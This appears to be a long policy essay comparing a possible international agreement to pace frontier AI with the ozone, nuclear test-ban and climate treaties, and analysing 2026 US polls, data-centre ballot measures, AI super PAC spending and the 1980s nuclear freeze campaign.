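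AI companies also have much more to lose than CFC producers did. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, about a hundred times what the CFC industry expected new rules to cost it over more than twenty years. The difference would still be very large after adjusting for inflation. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a chemical company, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

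The test ban is the closest precedent for governing a technology with AI's military value, since it bound rivals who kept building weapons. A similar AI agreement might require developers to test dangerous abilities only on networks sealed off from the internet. That could have prevented some of the summer's break-ins without asking either government to give up its lead. But unlike a bomb exploded underground, a model still exists after a sealed test, and someone could steal or release it. Checking limits on training also raises the old problem of inspections, and Chatham House thinks China cannot accept any that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

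Climate change is the closest economic parallel because particular companies make the profits while the whole world benefits from restraint. An AI agreement could start with far fewer countries than a climate agreement, but there would be much less time. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came thirteen years after the first warning, and richer countries took another nine years to phase out CFCs. Even the fifteen months between the protocol's signing and its entry into force would be too long on Amodei's timetable.

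### Does agreement require a crisis?

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global AI rules "may only become possible" when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could create the opening. Its examples include the Chernobyl accident, which led to nuclear safety conventions, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new banking rules. It does not welcome a crisis or assume that one would automatically produce good rules. The stronger claim that only a crisis brings agreement fits some of the ozone, nuclear test and climate agreements better than others.

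| Danger | Early warning | Later shock | First binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | September 1987 |
| Nuclear fallout | 1954 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 |
| Climate change | 1988 | No single event | December 1997 |

The test ban fits best, because it came ten months after the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba. But the two countries had been negotiating since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a partial ban two months before the crisis. This supports Chatham House's other, more modest argument that crises tend to put existing mechanisms into effect instead of creating new ones.

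The ozone hole was a shock but not a disaster, since scientists measured it before anyone could count the victims. Governments agreed on limits before the evidence was complete. UNEP (1989), an assessment for the UN's environment programme, attributed the hole mainly to man-made chemicals two years after the treaty. The United States had banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the hole. Governments reached climate agreements without a crisis, but these were weak, and many deadly heatwaves and floods since then have not led to a strong one. A crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement, but in two of the three cases a frightening event seems to have helped governments finish work they had already begun.

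The AI break-ins of summer 2026 partly test Chatham House's argument, because they happened after it was published. Within eight weeks of Anthropic's first disclosure, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the heads of the four largest American developers had endorsed a slower pace. After Chernobyl, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, but years longer to agree on the safety of the plants themselves. The response to AI has also begun with warnings, and by early December no government had accepted a binding international limit on the models its companies may train.

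It is too early to call that a failure, since the ozone hole took more than two years to produce a treaty. But campaigners do not think the world can wait that long this time. After leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* and asked for practical solutions to match the urgency. The day before, Miotti (2026) had urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

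According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the alternative to waiting for a crisis is to rethink the incentives of companies and states. The ozone negotiators changed incentives with trade restrictions and a fund. For AI, Chatham House recommends preparing treaty texts in advance, with agreed red lines, shutdown procedures and lines of communication, because the political opportunity that follows a crisis fades as attention moves on. Scher and colleagues have drafted such a text, but no government backs it, whereas two governments backed the draft test ban before the Cuban missile crisis.

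## What people say they want

Public pressure helped the campaigns against CFCs and nuclear fallout, and it could help an AI agreement if enough people want one. Most Americans want AI to slow down, with majorities ranging from 55% to 77% in five national polls in 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes what each pollster asked.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
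|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
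| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology "developing too fast", not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

### Why the answers range from 55% to 77%

The lowest and highest figures differ by 22 points, though both come from polls of adults taken about a week apart that asked what AI companies should do. Sampling error could explain a difference of only about 4 points.

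The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" probably explains much of the rest. Quinnipiac attached it to stopping and to slowing down, which gave people a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end. Someone who likes AI but wants it tested first could choose "stop" on those terms. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop and 14% to keep the current pace. In the CBS poll, which gave no reason or end point, the figures were 12% and 37%. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", which sound more dangerous than "research and development".

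The other three polls asked whether AI is moving too fast, but not whether anything should be done about it. The Economist/YouGov question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", and 21% said the pace was about right. The AP-NORC and Fox questions also mentioned that middle answer, and 27% and 33% chose it, respectively. Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development, months before the summer's break-ins.

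Whether a poll covered all adults or only registered voters seems to matter less. The two polls of registered voters found 59% and 71%, both within the range of the three polls of adults. Registered voters tend to be older, and older people are more concerned than younger people on some questions and less concerned on others. People under 30 worry more about AI's speed than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 84% of voters aged 65 and over call AI regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30.

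Comparing these polls can't isolate the effect of one phrase, because the pollsters differ in too many other ways. Testing several wordings in a single survey is more reliable. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight ways of asking about oversight in June 2026, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute campaigns for oversight, so its figures may overstate support, but the 19-point spread shows how much wording can affect the result.

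The break-ins may have changed opinion less than one would expect. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, the same figure the pollster found in October.

### Democrats and Republicans

Four of the five polls published results by party. AP-NORC counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Share saying too fast, or that companies should slow or stop | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
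|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 points |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 points |

The gap between the parties was at least twice as wide in the autumn as in January. By autumn, President Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democrats were attacking him for it in the midterm campaign. This may well have widened the gap, though the change of question could account for some of the difference.

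In three of the polls, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast, but only 41% of Republicans told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Some Republicans apparently dislike the speed but don't want anyone to hold American companies back.

### Worry, pace, rules and agreements

A person can fear a catastrophe without wanting a slowdown, or want safety rules without wanting a treaty. News reports often run these together. The best available figure for each is quite different:

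| What the poll measured | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about catastrophe | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| Wish for a slower pace | 64% say AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Support for rules on companies | 86% want independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| Support for international action | 51% want to coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 |

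**Worry.** Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The word "potentially" sets a low bar. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity in a Politico poll the same month. Far fewer people expect it to happen. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely when the magazine The Argument polled them in late May and early June.

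In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A campaign that mentions only AI acting on its own therefore leaves out the danger that worries more people.

AP-NORC has the best figure on pace because its question offers all three answers and gives no reason to prefer one. On what companies should do, the CBS figure of 55% is more cautious.

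Only 9% opposed the independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to out-compete China in technology and so had little reason to exaggerate support for going slower.

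Legislators can't tell from either result how strict the rules should be, because Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted and "independent safety standards" could be lax or strict. Support is lower when a question specifies strict regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August, 59% of respondents said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

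It is also unclear whom the public would trust to write the rules. Nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in AI company leaders. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In Fox's May poll, 54% of voters said the tech industry should bear a great deal of responsibility for addressing the issue, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Many people thus expect companies to act but don't trust their leaders, which fits Amodei's proposal for government-backed testing better than it fits self-regulation.

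**International agreement.** This is the weakest of the four figures. Fox asked voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%, well within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The question did not mention catastrophe, a treaty or China, so respondents might have had in mind anything from shared privacy rules to a global ban.

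People may respond better to a specific proposal. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties support an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon is easier to picture than "coordination", but this result is weak evidence of how people view limits on commercial models.

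In March and April 2025, RAND researchers asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans accept international bodies as overseers, but a public-private partnership can be entirely American, and the question was about running AI systems rather than inspecting them.

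The statistical analysis gives somewhat better support for the idea that people who care most about overseeing AI lean towards sharing that oversight with other countries. Respondents rated the importance of monitoring AI on a ten-point scale. With age, sex, income and views about competition with China held constant, each extra point raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, compared with about 12% for the US government.

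### When the question mentions China

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China take the lead, and several pollsters have asked respondents about that tradeoff. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox poll that asked respondents to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026.

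| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Opinion split |

Support for safety rules holds up better than support for slowing down when China is mentioned, partly because of the wording. It is easy to agree with the word "careful", and a safety rule might or might not make the United States lose its lead, whereas lost ground is the expected result of slowing down. In Change Research's poll, more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them even with the lead at stake, while Goddard singles out Trump's voters as especially keen to keep that lead.

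In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, found that support for developing AI fast rose by 14 points, to 33%, when questions in the same survey brought up China. Half of respondents still wanted limits. The fear of losing to China therefore did not lead a majority to favor speed, at least before the two parties had taken sides.

A serious gap in these polls is that none asked about an agreement binding both countries. They asked only whether Americans would hold back while China carries on. A mutual slowdown might be considerably more popular than the split in Politico's poll suggests. But respondents would have to believe that China would slow down too, and 74% of them, including two-thirds of Democrats, told America's New Majority Project that they did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Voters, like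 governments, may want to know how cheating would be detected before they support a deal.

Many Americans may also doubt that their country has a lead to give up. In June, 36% believed that China was ahead in AI and 12% that the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The argument for protecting a lead is less persuasive to people who think their country has already lost it, though some may want to race harder to catch up.

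### Human control comes before competition

AP-NORC asked adults how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with countries such as China.

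Pew Research Center had found much the same in June, when 43% of 3,488 adults (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats) called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The two pollsters asked different questions, but both found that competition with China matters a great deal to less than half the public.

AP-NORC asked respondents to rate each aim separately, so its figures do not show which aim people would give up if, for example, human control and competition conflicted. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on control, jobs and innovation, but Republicans put more weight on growth and competition, and Democrats on the environment.

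Public support for human control is useful to diplomats because Xi and Bessent both used similar words in November. But protecting jobs is just as popular, and a treaty against catastrophe would not help a truck driver who expects to lose work to a machine.

### Polls that campaigners paid for

Campaigners tend to ask about the policy they want, in terms that favour it. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the Statement on Superintelligence, found that 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In its survey report (Future of Life Institute, 2025), just under two-thirds also backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. As in Quinnipiac's question, the wording included a safety condition.

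*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports similar support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and found 58% opposed to companies building AI smarter than people at nearly everything. That is lower than the campaigners' figures but still a majority, so opposition to superintelligence does not seem to depend entirely on the campaigners' wording.

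Other sponsors' results need more caution. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. But it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to raise agreement, and mentioned no downside to the switch. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI threatens their livelihoods. The poll's headline result is credible mainly because it agrees with AP-NORC's ranking.

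### Outside the United States

Public demand for AI rules shows a common interest across countries. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, India and Nigeria. About 70% thought AI needed regulation.

Fear of AI varies much more between countries. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were considerably more willing to trust AI than people in rich ones. The communications firm Edelman found in early 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. A Pew survey that spring of 25 countries, not including China, found that about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

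People also disagree about who should regulate AI. Across the same 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The two governments whose restraint matters most therefore inspire less confidence abroad than the EU, which hosts few frontier developers. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that respondents in countries allied with the United States increasingly regard China as the leader in AI.

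Some Americans share the Group of 77's top concern, unequal access to AI. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected AI to narrow it.

None of these international surveys asked people in the United States and China whether they would accept slower AI development if the other country also slowed down. People who want rules at home might accept this, or they might still want their own country to stay ahead. The Chinese figures need particular care because trust in AI products is weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

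## Whether public support lasts and moves governments

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast does nothing to slow it down. Public opinion can hold an agreement together only if people go through five steps:

1. Concern: many people think there is a danger.
2. Salience: they give it a lot of weight against other issues.
3. Votes or protest: they choose candidates over it, or they march.
4. Legislation: the politicians they elect or frighten pass a law or ratify a treaty.
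5. Punishment: voters turn against a leader who later breaks the commitment.

Americans have clearly reached the first step on AI in general and are around the second. They have gone further on data centres, which some towns voted to ban outright in November 2026.

An issue can decide elections even if few voters consider it the nation's biggest problem. If a candidate leads 51% to 49% and 1% of voters switch to the opponent over AI, the race is tied. So a small group that votes on AI alone, and mostly switches in the same direction, may have more influence than a large majority that only expresses agreement in polls.

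### Last of thirteen issues

How high voters rank AI depends heavily on the question. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) let registered voters name any issue they wanted candidates to discuss. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters that covered 13 issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports October polls by AP-NORC and Gallup, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls from election day.

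| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | The one issue candidates should discuss, in the voter's own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Survey reported by Gold, September | Which of 13 issues voters care about | Last place | – |
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important to people's vote | 35% | Economy, 85%; Iran war, 64% |
| Gallup, October | Issues extremely important to people's vote for Congress | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |
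| CBS News, November | Major factors in people's vote | Over half (data centres) | – |

Hardly anyone brought up AI unprompted, but about a third called it important when a pollster mentioned it. AI's last-place ranking is especially believable because the survey's sponsor presumably hoped for a better result. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had made his name on AI regulation and had just lost a race for Congress.

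On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). None of these polls separates catastrophe from other things people dislike about AI, such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills. The salience of catastrophe alone is probably well below 35%.

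### What candidates ran on

Data centres were the AI issue that candidates used most visibly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split on them, with 44% in support. A year later, 72% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People usually object more to a building near them than to the same one elsewhere, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the change, but Brookings also describes a shift to outright opposition.

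Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after linking data centers to the cost of living. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause in data center construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and these voters had many other concerns.

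The local ballot measures are better evidence, since they asked only about data centres. Trapnell counts 41 of them in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and voters supported restrictions in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Several Ohio towns banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters' worries included electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

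Olson's theory helps explain why this opposition got so far so quickly. A town that bans a data centre keeps most of the benefit, in quiet, land and water, without needing other towns to cooperate. Preventing a catastrophe offers no such local reward, because the developer can train the same model in the next county and leave the town just as exposed to a dangerous AI system. If enough places refused, construction would become slower and more expensive, which would be a crude form of pacing, but developers might also build abroad instead.

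AI safety itself has had one prominent electoral test, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, known for co-authoring the state's frontier-AI law, came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so he did not win by opposing regulation.

### What the money bought

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards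 and has significant backing from Anthropic, which is also an AI company.

The Bores race was by far the most expensive fight. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports a slightly lower total from The Intercept, $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries. Bores lost even though the side that wanted regulation outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. He thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

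Leading the Future's candidate also lost in the competitive general-election race where it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost too, but Republicans did badly overall.

The midterm results are weak evidence about whether political spending can sway voters on AI, because the networks mostly avoided the contests that would have tested this. The Intercept's analysis found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losers, but about $170 million of the $250 million they spent came from cryptocurrency. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that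 AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### After the vote

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned technology executives after the election that they would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. This threat may matter sooner than the AI bill that Democrats have promised, because the president can veto a bill but not a committee's demand for a company's internal safety records.

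Congress has still not passed a law limiting frontier AI. The companies have changed their behaviour more than the federal government has, and they started before anyone voted.

### A party issue in Washington, less so at home

The parties moved apart on the pace of AI during 2026. Trump defended his refusal to slow down by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Hendrix. Two-thirds of adults disapprove of how he handles AI, according to the AP-NORC poll in Fortune.

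Data centres divide the parties less. In the CBS exit polls, most people who opposed them voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. This opposition hurt Republican politicians only where some of their own voters cared enough about the issue to stop voting for them.

Partisanship would be a serious problem for a treaty. The Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, and neither party has come near holding that many seats for decades. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor from the other party can abandon it, as happened twice with the Paris climate agreement.

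### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Some critics of AI companies think talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms, such as biased algorithms. If they are right, campaigners for a catastrophe treaty would compete for attention with people worried about jobs and discrimination.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then measured how worried they were about different dangers. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines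 they had read.

Samples this large would probably have revealed a big distraction effect. But reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage, and the researchers measured concern, which is only the first of the five steps. People can become more worried about extinction and still choose a senator based on the candidate's position on petrol prices.

There is less evidence about which arguments raise support for rules or treaties. The surveys that tested the effect of mentioning China or changing the wording came from groups with a position to promote. The midterms suggest that an argument about electricity bills can get people to vote, but voters' opposition to a data centre because of its noise does not show that they would support letting foreign inspectors into one.

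Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that campaigners can argue about electricity bills and extinction at once. People with either concern could form a coalition to slow data centre construction. The coalition would probably split once a company offered to pay for its own power station, because that would address the concern about bills but not the one about extinction.

### Thinking you are in the minority

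People may also hold back because they underestimate how many others agree with them. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, asking whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would do so.

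On average, 69% were willing to contribute, but people guessed that only 43% of others were. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

A mistake like this can stop people from acting even when most of them want to. Suppose the willing 69% will pay only if they expect at least half the population to join in. Because they believe only 43% will, none of them pays, and when nobody pays, they conclude that they were right. In a related American experiment, correcting people's beliefs about others made them more willing to act against climate change. However, some of the 69% would surely drop out when they had to pay, because saying you would pay is easier than paying.

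The nearest equivalent for AI is a spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The share naming AI or data centres was similar among Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%).

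Pew's July poll suggests that the staff were about right at the time, even though the data-centre votes have since made this look like a misjudgement. They were also estimating salience, whereas Andre and colleagues measured support. A proper AI version of that study would ask people in the United States and China whether they would accept slower development if the other country slowed down too, and what share of people in each country they think would say the same. If both publics underestimated each other, publishing the true figures would be an inexpensive way to build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, though it wouldn't show either side what the other's government was doing.

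### The case that opinion is shallow

Sceptics doubt that any of this support is firm enough to rely on. Most people have never had to think about how fast AI should advance, so they may be making up an answer when asked, which would explain why small changes in wording change the results so much.

Voters also take cues from politicians they already like. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that, across a series of election issues, people often adopted their preferred candidate's position but much less often switched candidates because of one. The growing party gap over AI fits this pattern. If Trump signed a pacing agreement with Xi, many Republicans who now oppose a slowdown might well come to support one.

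Advertising can also shift opinion. In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomise when and where it ran about $2 million of television and radio advertisements. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect had mostly disappeared a week later. An industry that could afford to advertise continuously might sustain such an effect.

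The data-centre votes are the best evidence against the sceptics' view that public opinion follows leaders. Opposition grew even though Trump championed AI and the industry spent heavily, and it included most Republicans. People had a direct reason to form their own view because they pay electricity bills. But voters have no direct experience of an AI catastrophe and know about it mainly from experts, executives and politicians, so the sceptics are probably right that opinion on it would largely follow leaders. Public support would therefore be less useful for forcing an unwilling government to act, though it would help a willing one, which could bring many of its own voters along.

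### Nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s got further along the five steps than the movement to slow AI has. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. It was a single demand that anyone could repeat, and neither country would have to stop alone. In most polls, about seven in ten Americans supported it.

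| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1982 | Up to a million people rally in New York for disarmament |
| August 1982 | The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution, 204 to 202 |
| November 1982 | Voters in eight of nine states back a freeze |
| May 1983 | The House passes a freeze resolution, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | The Senate sets a freeze proposal aside, 58 to 40 |
| November 1984 | President Reagan, who opposes a freeze, wins 49 states |
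| December 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign a treaty abolishing a class of missiles |

The campaign changed votes in Congress within a year, but the House resolution was not binding, and three weeks after passing it the House approved money for a new missile, the MX. The resolution let legislators satisfy the movement without giving anything up, and one that recognised AI safety as a global public good could do the same.

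Polls still found large majorities for the freeze in 1984, when the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it and lost badly. Many people who wanted a freeze voted for Reagan because they cared more about the economy or liked him better. But support for the freeze fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead, much as Americans hesitate today when a question mentions China.

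Reagan also adopted some of the movement's message. In April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he offered talks on cutting weapons, which sounded better than freezing them. In 1983 he promised a defence against missiles. With negotiations under way and the president talking about peace, the danger seemed less urgent and fewer people came to protests.

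It is hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves for the 1987 treaty. Some historians think it pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Others point to his own dislike of nuclear weapons and to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and was far more willing to make concessions than his predecessors. Most plausibly, public pressure made an agreement attractive to Reagan, who then had to wait for a Soviet leader who also wanted one.

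Five and a half years passed between the New York rally and the treaty, but intense public attention lasted for perhaps two of them. A movement to slow AI could hardly count on more, so it would have to use that short period to secure measures that keep working after attention fades. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions did so because they penalised countries outside the treaty whether or not the public was still paying attention.

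### Would voters punish a broken promise?

Voters seem to dislike leaders who go back on their word. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans to judge a president in a hypothetical foreign crisis. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. If voters reacted the same way to broken AI agreements, foreign governments could trust the United States a little more to keep the ones it signs.

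The climate record is less encouraging. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement during his first term, and voters reelected him in 2024. Leaving may have lost him some support, but other issues mattered more to voters. A leader who could say that China cheated first would find it even easier to leave an AI agreement.

Voters must also find out about a breach before they can punish it. The United States announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, so the public knew. If a government quietly let a company exceed a training limit, voters would depend on inspectors, whistleblowers or journalists to tell them. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so Americans would have to rely on inspection and on what China would lose by breaking the agreement.
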